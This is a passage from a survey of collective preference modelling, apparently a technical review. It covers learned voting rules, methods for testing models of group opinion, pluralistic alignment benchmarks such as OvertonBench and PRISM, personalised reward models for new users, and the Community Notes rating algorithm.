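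| | Elects the Condorcet winner | Neutrality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on axioms | 94.2 | 72.5 | 41.8 |
| Same network, averaged over renamings | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |

Running the network on every possible renaming of the options and averaging the results guarantees full neutrality, whatever the network has learned. This takes 120 runs for five options and 3.6 million for ten. With averaging, the network picked different winners from each established rule in at least about 9 per cent of elections. It is therefore a new compromise between the axioms, but it did only about as well overall as Stable Voting, a recent rule designed by people.

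### Rules learned from judgements of fairness

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe a 2024 study by Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal that trained neural networks called Set Transformers on real and artificial budgeting votes. The networks learned existing rules and produced new ones that met objectives such as fair representation.

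*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) fine-tunes a small language model to predict how people would rate recommendations made to a group. The ratings come from an earlier study, in which 288 participants rated restaurant recommendations for imaginary groups on fairness, satisfaction and likely agreement. For each new group, the system applies six fixed rules, such as adding up all members' ratings or letting members take turns to choose. The model then rates each rule's recommendation five times, and the system uses the rule with the highest average.

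A further 284 people judged the results on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's choices averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for turn-taking, the best fixed rule. They also scored highest for agreement, by 0.81 to 0.76, but slightly below turn-taking for satisfaction, by 0.68 to 0.70. The overall differences between methods were statistically significant only for agreement. The clearest gains were in groups split into two camps, where the system beat adding up the ratings on both fairness and agreement. This is modest evidence that the best rule depends on how a group is divided. But the judges were outsiders looking at imaginary groups of five, and every decision was about a restaurant, so it is unclear whether what the system learned about fairness would apply to other decisions, such as a town budget.

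If a council asks a language model for the group's choice directly, instead of keeping the six rules explicit, it could change its voting rule without noticing when it switches models. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) compared four models on this task. The choices of three mostly resembled adding up the ratings, while the fourth came closest to picking the option with the highest rating from any single person.

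### Strategic voters

If a deterministic voting rule lets any of three or more options win and isn't a dictatorship, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and it also applies when the rule is a neural network. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained networks to act as strategic voters in elections with up to six options and 21 voters. Large enough networks learned to gain from misreporting under every rule tested, knowing only which option won each one-to-one contest, though some rules were harder to exploit than others.

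Strategic voting also changes the distribution of ballots that a learned rule receives. If the council fits the rule to sincere votes and people then find out how to gain from it, the next election will no longer resemble the examples. An and Du describe work by Li, Shah and Giusti that trains a network against an attacker who alters votes to change the winner. This should help against similar attacks, but real voters may find others. Transfer to elections with strategic voters is the least certain kind, because none of the transfer tests above used ballots from people who knew the learned rule and had something to gain.

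### Should people be able to check the rule?

Anyone can recount a Borda election by hand, and a proof that Borda treats voters and options equally covers every election. If the losing side doubts a result from a network with ten million parameters, it can only run the network again. An and Du list as an open problem how to certify that a learned rule satisfies its axioms, beyond testing it on samples.

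Those who favour learning reply that the guarantees of fixed rules are weaker than they look. A theorem can show that a rule can violate an axiom without showing how often it will. An and Du cite work by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson which suggests that established committee rules may violate axioms frequently on realistic votes. Networks trained for a particular population can have fewer violations on that population's votes. Networks could also give quick answers for rules that are slow to compute, such as Kemeny, although Anil and Bao could test this only with ten options or fewer, where exact answers could still be computed.

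These arguments are stronger for a recommender system that makes millions of small decisions than for a town that makes a few contested ones. The town can also learn a rule and still be able to recount the votes. If it uses examples to choose the points in a scoring rule, it gets a short list of numbers that it can publish before the vote, and anonymity and neutrality hold whatever the numbers are. However, no choice of points will elect the Condorcet winner in every election that has one.

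## How should a collective preference model be tested?

Suppose a town council has fitted a model to residents' past votes and wants to use it on next year's proposals. It needs to know how often the model is wrong about people who have never voted and proposals nobody has voted on. It also has to specify whose votes the model is meant to predict. A model that accurately predicts the votes of residents who join online consultations may be wrong about the town's adults as a whole, and only a test on a random sample of adults would show this.

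### Holding out people and issues

Suppose a random sample of 1,000 adults has voted on 100 past issues. The council can set aside 200 people and 20 issues, which divides the votes into four blocks.

| | 80 training issues | 20 held-out issues |
|---|---|---|
| 800 training people | 64,000 votes for training | 16,000 votes to test new issues |
| 200 held-out people | 16,000 votes to test new people | 4,000 votes to test new people on new issues |

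The council trains the model on the first block and reports a separate score for each of the others. It must also choose the model's settings using only the training block, because if it tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will be too high.

A single split may give a good score by chance. The council can instead divide the people and the issues into five parts each and train the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different combination of one part of the people and one part of the issues. Every vote then serves exactly once as a test of a new person on a new issue, and each run still trains on 64 per cent of the votes.

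Related issues have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. If the training data include a vote on opening the library on Sundays, a test on longer weekend library hours isn't really a test on a new issue. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, removed training questions whose wording matched a test question. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) splits its data by whole study, with 63 for training and 15 for testing. The dates of the test surveys matter too, because a language model's original training text may include published survey results. Imam couldn't rule this out for most of the held-out surveys, which predate the underlying language model.

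Each score also needs a margin of error. If a model correctly predicts the majority side on 16 of 20 held-out issues, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, even if thousands of people voted on each issue. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate such intervals. The council draws 20 issues at random from its 20, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of these scores. A claim about new people as well as new issues also requires drawing people in the same way, to account for the uncertainty from having tested only some people.

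Imam's main test covers 114,729 group results from only 278 questions, so the bootstrap resamples whole questions. On average, the model put 4.5 per cent of answers in the wrong category, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.5. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because a hard question usually increases both models' errors. The model's lead over a simple demographic method was 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

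### How the measures disagree

Suppose the test covers three held-out proposals and 100 held-out residents, 80 from the town centre and 20 from the outskirts. The council will adopt the most popular proposal. The table gives the actual support in per cent and three models' predictions for the whole town.

| | Centre | Outskirts | Whole town | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
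| Bike lane | 65 | 20 | 56 | 41 | 56 | 76 |
| Library hours | 50 | 60 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 72 |
| Night bus | 30 | 80 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

Model A predicts a yes or a no for each resident and gets 85 per cent of them right. But all 15 of its mistakes on the bike lane count supporters as opponents, and 14 of those supporters are in the centre. Model B gives every resident the same probability of saying yes, which happens to equal the town's actual support. Model C also gives every resident the same probability, but it is always 20 points too high.

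| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 85% | 56% | 49% |
| Calibration error | 15 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Error in support percentage | 7 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Rank correlation | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the right winner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error for the worst-served group | 8 points | 28 points | 29 points |

For individual accuracy, any probability above 50 per cent counts as a yes. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of votes are yes when it predicts a 70 per cent chance of a yes. Model A's yes and no predictions count as probabilities of 100 and 0 per cent for this measure. Rank correlation is 1 when the model puts the proposals in the right order and −1 when it reverses the order. The last row gives the average error in predicted support for the group where that error is largest.

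The council would do better using Model C than Model A to pick the winner, even though Model C is the worst at predicting individuals. But it shouldn't use Model C to decide which proposals have majority support, because Model C predicts 60 per cent support for a night bus that 60 per cent oppose. Model B is perfect for the town as a whole but inaccurate for the outskirts.

With more than two possible answers, the usual measure is total variation distance, the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real ones. For yes/no questions, it equals the error in predicted support. If 50 per cent of people say yes, 10 per cent are unsure and 40 per cent say no, but a model predicts 50, 40 and 10, its support figure is right but the distance is 30 points.

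Calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts a reward model's scores for each person, because some raters use a narrow part of a 0-to-100 scale and others use all of it. It multiplies the scores by a number, almost always positive, and adds a constant. This cut the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of comparisons the model got right stayed at 68.3 per cent, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which response has the higher score.

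### Baselines

A model should do better than the council could without it. The simplest baseline for predicting individuals' answers is to assume that everyone gives the most common one. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this baseline on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. It was right 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for random guessing. A simulated respondent (a language model answering as a particular person) that had only the person's demographic details was right 60.4 per cent of the time, just 1.1 percentage points above the baseline.

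A stronger baseline predicts each person's answer from their party. Suppose a town has two equally large parties, and a proposal has 80 per cent support in one and 25 per cent in the other. Predicting a yes for everyone is right 52.5 per cent of the time, while predicting each party's majority answer is right 77.5 per cent of the time. A model with 75 per cent accuracy would look good compared with predicting a yes for everyone, but the council would predict more accurately by just asking residents for their party. Each party's majority answer has to be estimated from the people in the training data. A new proposal has no training answers, so the baseline has to use answers on similar past issues.

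Imam compares the language model's predictions for groups with three baselines, which are the national figure, a demographic model, and a rule that assumes each group differs from the national figure as much as it did last time. On new questions, the language model beat all three. On surveys conducted after the underlying model's release, which mostly repeated old questions, the third baseline was off by 4.1 points and Imam's model by 4.6. Imam deserves credit for reporting this result, having founded the company that sells simulations based on the model.

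Tests of personalised reward models need a baseline that is given no information about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), models without a user profile still chose the right response 70 to 75 per cent of the time, because individual preferences overlap with general ones, such as a preference for clarity. A personalised model that scores 75 per cent on this test may therefore have learned nothing about individuals.

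If the council can still ask some people about the proposal, the model also has to be more accurate than those people's answers alone. On a fairly evenly split yes/no question, the average error from asking $n$ random people is about $40/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so Model A's error of 7 points is about the same as the average error from asking 33 people.

### The ceiling set by inconsistent people

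No model can predict every answer, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later, 79.5 per cent of the answers matched. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) found 81.7 per cent agreement on a different set of tasks, giving partial credit for close numerical answers.

Many papers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, which can make the model look better than it is. Park and colleagues' best simulation without extra training, which used interviews and survey answers, was right 72.8 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent of people's own consistency. But predicting the most common answer reaches 75 per cent of that consistency. The simulation gained 13.5 of the 20 points between the most common answer and people's own consistency, or about two thirds. The simulation based on demographics gained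 about a twentieth.

The retest figure isn't a strict limit, either. Suppose each person has a usual answer to a yes/no question and gives it with probability $p$ each time. Two answers match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 79.5 per cent when $p$ is about 88 per cent. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 88 per cent of the time, more often than if it predicted the person's earlier answer.

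Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a large group, so a test of predicted population percentages is limited instead by its sample. If only 50 residents of the outskirts took part and they split evenly, even a model that predicted the outskirts' true support exactly would appear to be off by about 6 points on average.

### Three aims for pluralistic models

The measures so far ask whether a model predicts people's answers. Many developers want a chatbot to represent disagreement in what it writes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced three aims for such pluralistic models:

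- Overton pluralism: a single response includes the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that are acceptable in public debate.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a view or perspective that the user specifies.
- Distributional pluralism: over many responses, the model gives each answer as often as people in the population do.

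Suppose 60 per cent of residents want a night bus, 30 per cent want it only at weekends, and 10 per cent oppose it. A response that explains all three views meets the first aim, even if it doesn't say how many people hold each. A model that says "yes" in 60 per cent of conversations, "weekends only" in 30 per cent and "no" in 10 per cent meets the third aim, although each user sees only one view. Neither result shows whether the model could make the opponents' case properly when asked.

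The score for each aim can also be misleading. A model can raise its coverage by adding views that nobody holds, so a test should also count how many of its views have real supporters. Steering can move a model's predictions too far. Suppose a model predicts 50 per cent support by default and 10 per cent when told to answer as residents of the outskirts would. It has responded to the instruction, but if actual support there is 40 per cent, its error has grown from 10 points to 30.

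The aims can also conflict. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measured how many of the claims in a crowd's answers a model includes, and found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Steering may require adapting to the user, but here it reduced coverage.

### Whose judgements count?

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 papers up to October 2026, argues that a test has to name both its aim and its human reference, the people whose judgements define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. In the paper's example, two groups are equally large, and support is 80 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall support of 50 per cent exactly, but is wrong by 60 points about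 each group.

Only 29 of the 70 papers specified both an aim and a reference clearly enough to classify. All four that tested the coverage of views used a whole population as the reference. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, so a high coverage score doesn't yet show whether a model captures, for instance, disagreements among rural residents.

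Smaller groups have larger sampling errors, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report group sizes and uncertainty. They also ask researchers to report how they obtained the model's answers. Sampling a chatbot's answers many times may give a different distribution from asking it to state percentages.

A mismatch with the population isn't always a fault. A council might want a discussion tool to give minority arguments more space than their share of the vote. The council should then state that goal and test the tool against it.

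### The main datasets

| Dataset | People sampled | What it can test | Held out in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US adults in Pew Research Center polls | Opinions of demographic groups | Nothing, when used in SimBench |
| GlobalOpinionQA | National survey samples | Opinions by country | Nothing, when used in SimBench |
| SimBench | People from over 130 countries, in 20 datasets | Answer distributions for populations and groups | Nothing, because models get no training answers |
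| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Individuals' choices between chatbot responses | Whole people |
| Community Alignment | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Different people's choices on the same prompts | No standard split, but its structure allows either |
| OvertonBench | 1,208 US adults | Coverage of views | Chatbots, but not people or issues |

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA with 18 other datasets and asks models to predict how a described group answered. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing that every answer is equally common, an easy baseline because it requires no knowledge of the survey. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. If 90 per cent of people say yes to a yes/no question, a score of 40 corresponds roughly to predicting 66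 per cent. These scores cover all 20 datasets, not OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA alone, and the models tested are now well behind the best available. In Imam's tests, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 put less than 4 per cent of answers in the wrong category on new questions, though they received the national figure as a starting point.

PRISM records who made each choice, so models can be tested on new people. Raj trained a reward model on 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others, where it picked the preferred response 64.0 per cent of the time. *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised model, reports 65.3 per cent on PRISM, and 65.2 per cent when large and small groups of users count equally. The 1.3-point difference from Raj's figure is too small to interpret, because the margin of error would be about as large even if Raj's 5,402 test comparisons were all independent. Papers also select participants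 differently. Raj uses 1,391, while *One Adapts to Any* keeps 1,287.

Low scores on PRISM may partly reflect the responses people had to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that when a model generates four responses in the usual way, at least one expresses traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. People who would prefer such a response usually cannot show it. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 per cent.

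Zhang and colleagues collected the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment in this way, from participants balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. In a related survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, the values expressed by 21 chatbots matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, which helps in studying disagreement. But a percentage from ten people has a standard error of up to 16 points, so the dataset is better for estimating averages over many prompts than the exact split on one prompt.

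*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, which measures coverage with 60 questions, each answered by about 60 people. Participants write their own view, vote on other people's views, and rate how well responses from eight chatbots represent their own. The benchmark sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, and a response covers a group if its members rate the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

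The chatbots covered between 35 and 42 per cent of the groups on average, whereas covering just one group per question would give 17 per cent. With groups weighted by size, however, only DeepSeek V3 did better than covering the largest group every time, by 53 to 52 per cent. Results also depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and, with groups weighted by size, last on the 45 others.

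### Forced choices

Most preference datasets record only the response a person liked best. If someone finds two responses equally good and picks one at random, a model can predict the choice only half the time, but its wrong predictions do no harm.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt separately. If the prompt asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, people might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79 per cent of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were each accepted by a majority.

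That figure is less striking given that only three people judged each prompt and they accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The better evidence is that participants accepted nearly two of the three responses on average. A forced choice would have hidden this, but a test can show it by letting people approve several responses or declare a tie.

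### Replacing human raters with a model

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model as the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well each participant would feel represented by a chatbot's response. The model was given the person's written view and their ratings of other chatbots' responses to the same question, so the test didn't involve new people or new questions. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge added little to the human ratings.

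Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's results and the human ones. They calculated it by replacing one chatbot's human ratings with the judge's at a time, so seven of the eight chatbots kept their human scores in every comparison. Ranking all eight by the judge's scores, which the paper also lists, gives a correlation of about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first.

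The paper also gives judge-only scores for three newer models on the political questions: 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge's scores were off by as much as 0.10 for models with human ratings, so the 0.02 gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to show which covers more views. Adding more judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes.

The wording of the judge's instructions can change what the test measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used the OvertonBench questions but asked the judge whether a response included a person's perspective, instead of whether that person would feel represented. A response that mentions someone's view in half a sentence might count as including it without making that person feel represented, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

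Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down a long list of models and then asking people about the models that remain. The shortlist shouldn't be too short, because the judge's top two included only one of the two models people rated highest, and its top four included three of the highest-rated four.

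## How well do models predict people who gave few or no judgements?

Farid, the resident whom the town has not yet contacted, has cast no votes. Without any information about him, a model can only predict what residents in general would say. A few answers from him could improve the prediction, because a person's opinions tend to be related. For example, someone who wants trees on one street probably wants them on the next. Most of the methods in this section assume that people differ along a few hidden dimensions. If so, a handful of answers should be enough to estimate where a new person falls on them.

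### A weighted sum of features

The most common version makes a person's score for an option a weighted sum:

$$r_h(x) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{h2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x)$$

Here $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$ are features of option $x$, which are the same for everyone, and $w_{h1}$ to $w_{hd}$ are the weights that person $h$ puts on them. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons. For a new person, the method fits only the weights.

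Suppose the model has learned two features of town projects, greenery and low cost. Farid prefers a garden rated 3 for greenery and 2 for low cost, or (3, 2), to a playground rated (2, 3), which suggests that he gives greenery more weight. He also prefers flower boxes (1, 4) to a pond (2, 1), which suggests that the weight on greenery is less than three times the weight on low cost. Weights of 0.6 for greenery and 0.3 for low cost fit both answers. With these weights, a tree-lined square (4, 1) scores 2.7 and new street lights (1, 2) score 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 82 per cent probability that Farid would choose the square over the lights.

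Any other weights that fit both answers also favour the square, but they differ on whether a hedge with (3, 1) beats benches with (2, 3), because that depends on whether greenery matters more than twice as much as cost. A third answer could settle this. Real answers are noisy, so most methods also pull the weights towards zero or towards the average person's weights, to stop one odd choice from counting too much.

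This is similar to the matrix factorisation in the first section, but the network calculates the features from an option's text, so it can score options that nobody has judged. The features also limit what the model can learn about Farid. If Farid mainly cares about noise and no feature measures it, more answers from him will help very little.

### More people or more answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues call these learned quantities reward features. They start with a case where 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. A chatbot that gives everyone the same response disappoints nearly half of them, while one that adapts its response to each person's preference could satisfy everybody. A developer therefore wants a model that adapts to people who weren't among its raters, and needs to know how many raters it takes to train one.

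Suppose $m$ randomly chosen raters each make $n$ comparisons. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how wrong each prediction is. For a single model chosen in advance, Barreto and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss in the sample differs from the population's by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left(g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right), \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

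$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much people's average losses differ. Recruiting more people shrinks the whole bound, while asking each person more questions shrinks only the term with $V_{\text{within}}$.

Suppose a model is wrong about 28 per cent of the time, which makes the total variance 0.2. Suppose also that 0.16 of this variance is within people and 0.04 is between them. The table shows the bound for 10,000 comparisons with a 5 per cent chance of error.

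| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.9 |

If the developer starts with 500 raters and doubles the number of questions, the bound falls only from 2.9 to 2.8 points. Doubling the number of raters lowers it to 2.0. With 500 raters, even unlimited questions can't lower it below 2.7.

One comparison per rater gives the smallest bound, but it would be a poor way to train a model that adapts to individuals. The bound describes only how accurately the sample measures a model's loss, and a single answer from each person reveals very little about how that person's preferences relate to each other. A sensible design would probably have many raters answer several questions each.

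Choosing the best of many models again widens the bound, so models that distinguish between people can need more data because they are more varied. This extra flexibility can reduce the lowest error any model could reach if people disagree, but it doesn't help if everyone agrees.

A second theoretical result separates the two kinds of data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, study a model that describes each person as a blend of $K$ typical people. For a simple version, they bound the extra error on new people by a quantity of order

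$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the training data, $m$ is now the number of answers from each person, including the new one, and $D$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each option. The first term is the cost of learning what people have in common, and the second is the cost of placing the new person. With $K$ small, a few answers go a long way. But $D$ is often around 1,000, and then the first term stays above 1 until the training data include more than a million people. The formula therefore helps to explain the method but can't tell a developer how many people to recruit.

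### Tests on simulated people

Barreto and colleagues simulated people so that they could control how much those people disagreed. They measured 13 characteristics of each chatbot response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and assigned each simulated person a like or dislike for each characteristic, which allows 8,192 different combinations. The model learned its own features from these people's choices alone. Neither the 500 people nor the responses used in the test were in the training data.

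With ten answers from each new person, the model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of their choices. Ten choices between two responses have only 1,024 possible patterns, so the model couldn't have told everyone apart. Thirty answers were enough for it to adapt well, and 50 helped only slightly more when it had learned at least 32 features. Accuracy also rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts.

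In the same experiment, refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to the new person's ten choices did no better than leaving it unchanged, so it apparently matters that the features come from data that record who made each choice. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given the ten choices in their instructions, did no better than chance. Both models are now old, and people who like adverbs and dislike synonyms would have been rare in their training text.

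The gain over a pooled model depends on how much the simulated people disagree. Real people agree much more than simulated people do when likes and dislikes are equally common. In that case, every simulated person has an exact opposite, so every comparison splits the population evenly and no pooled model can exceed 50 per cent accuracy.

A second experiment used existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each reward model in turn served as the new person and supplied 50 answers. The adaptive model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But the experiment kept only comparisons on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so it too favoured personalisation.

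### Other designs

The model in *PAL* gives each person an ideal point and assumes that they prefer whichever response is closer to it. For example, someone who thinks a vacant lot should ideally be 60 per cent green would choose 50 per cent over 90. A model that instead gave greenery a positive weight would always predict that they choose the greener lot.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network that takes a few of a person's comparisons and outputs a range of plausible positions for that person. This variational method (VPL) needs no further fitting for a new person, and researchers can use the width of the range to choose the most informative question. *LoRe*, the method of Bose and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum as the reward-features method, but its weights can't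 be negative and must add up to 1.

Bose and colleagues tested all three designs on new people. The table shows the percentage of choices that each predicted correctly.

| New people | Answers from each | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 20 people who rated summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
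| 643 PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model on the two groups of real people. LoRe's lead on the Reddit summaries was 6.2 points when each training rater supplied 100 comparisons and 2.4 points when each supplied 150, mainly because the pooled model improved.

LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM, after about four answers per person, is probably not real. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The published accuracy was 71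 per cent rather than 98, but Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected the published figures. The LoRe column needs to be recalculated, and the other columns may too.

*PAL* reports a much larger gain. With ten answers from each new person, its method predicted 91.6 per cent of choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 55.4 per cent for a pooled method. In the version of the data it used, however, most people always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one, so one or two answers are enough to identify a person's group.

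Predictions of the raters' real choices are harder to personalise. An earlier version of the work, Chen, Rege and colleagues' *PAL* preprint (2024), used data without these artificial labels. A model with a single typical person predicted 59.3 per cent of choices by known raters, and one with five typical people predicted 59.7 per cent. For new raters, both models predicted about 59 per cent. The gain may be small mainly because of how raters were selected, since the organisers kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers' own judgements.

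Another approach, used by *P-GenRM* and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), is to describe the person in words and give the description to a language model. People can read and correct a written profile, which they can't do with a list of weights. *P-GenRM* also groups similar profiles, so it can draw on the nearest group when someone has given few answers. On PRISM, though, *P-GenRM*'s score was too close to that of Raj's reward model to show a clear advantage for the profiles.

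### Do real people differ enough for this to help?

Eldagla and colleagues tested this by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They fitted the model to people in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described in the last section. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the participants had made a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal part had no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

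They then fitted personal weights for 60 new people in Community Alignment.

| Answers from each new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped, and with five or ten answers they lowered accuracy by about a point on average, presumably because they were fitting noise. The shared weights used no answers from the new people and were still 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. In another check, Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 participants into two halves. Weights learned from one half correctly predicted 67.0 per cent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 per cent for weights learned from that other half.

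The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. For simulated people who were given different preferences, personal weights were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a single set of shared weights. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in PRISM's responses, with about as many comparisons per person as in the real data, accuracy was 83 per cent.

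This is good evidence against large gains from weights of this kind, but weaker evidence that people hardly differ. All the features came from one pretrained reward model, which had learned from pooled judgements. If that model discards the details people disagree about, no set of weights can recover them. The planted preferences don't test this, since they used directions that the features already contained. On PRISM, the narrow range of responses described in the last section may also hide some differences between people.

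Part of the problem may be that a few answers produce overconfident weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a range of possible positions and compares that range with patterns learned from the whole population. It reports higher accuracy than VPL, PAL and LoRe on new people in three datasets, including PRISM. Answers from a new person can also make more complicated models less accurate. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), this happened to two models that combine several specialised networks when they were given 50 answers from each simulated new user, although the paper's own version improved.

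### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system that attaches corrections to posts on X, uses hidden dimensions for a different purpose. It needs to decide which notes to show everyone, so it estimates each rater's outlook in order to discount it. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) sets out, predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

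$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity, $i_n$ is the note's general helpfulness, $f_u$ is the rater's position on a single scale and $f_n$ is the note's slant on the same scale. The system derives the scale from the ratings alone, as the one that best explains who disagrees with whom. On X it mostly reflects the main political divide.

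Suppose raters belong to two camps with positions of +1 and −1, $\mu$ is 0.3, and no rater is unusually generous. If everyone in the first camp finds a note helpful and nobody in the second does, the formula fits exactly with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2. Helpfulness stays at 0.2 even if the first camp supplies 1,000 of the 1,100 ratings, making 91 per cent of them favourable. If 80 per cent of each camp finds a second note helpful, that note has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.5. The threshold for publication is 0.40, so only the second note appears. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X used a simple majority rule until 28 February 2022. Both notes would have passed under that rule.

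The real calculation also penalises estimates far from zero, so a note needs many ratings as well as support from both sides. This guards against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check in the core algorithm except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had ratings favourable enough to pass, but too few of them. The paper proposes publishing more of these notes, and sooner, by comparing each with the platform's past decisions.

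Even a note with plenty of ratings has been rated only by volunteer contributors. Agreement between the two camps of contributors doesn't necessarily mean agreement between the two camps of the public, since people who enjoy rating corrections may be unusual in both. The formula also works only if contributors rate honestly, and incentives can change how they rate. X gives them a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status, so those who expect to be outvoted have a reason to rate with the majority or not rate at all. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) analyses how contributors aligned with the minority shifted after X introduced this score, and how participation on controversial content changed.

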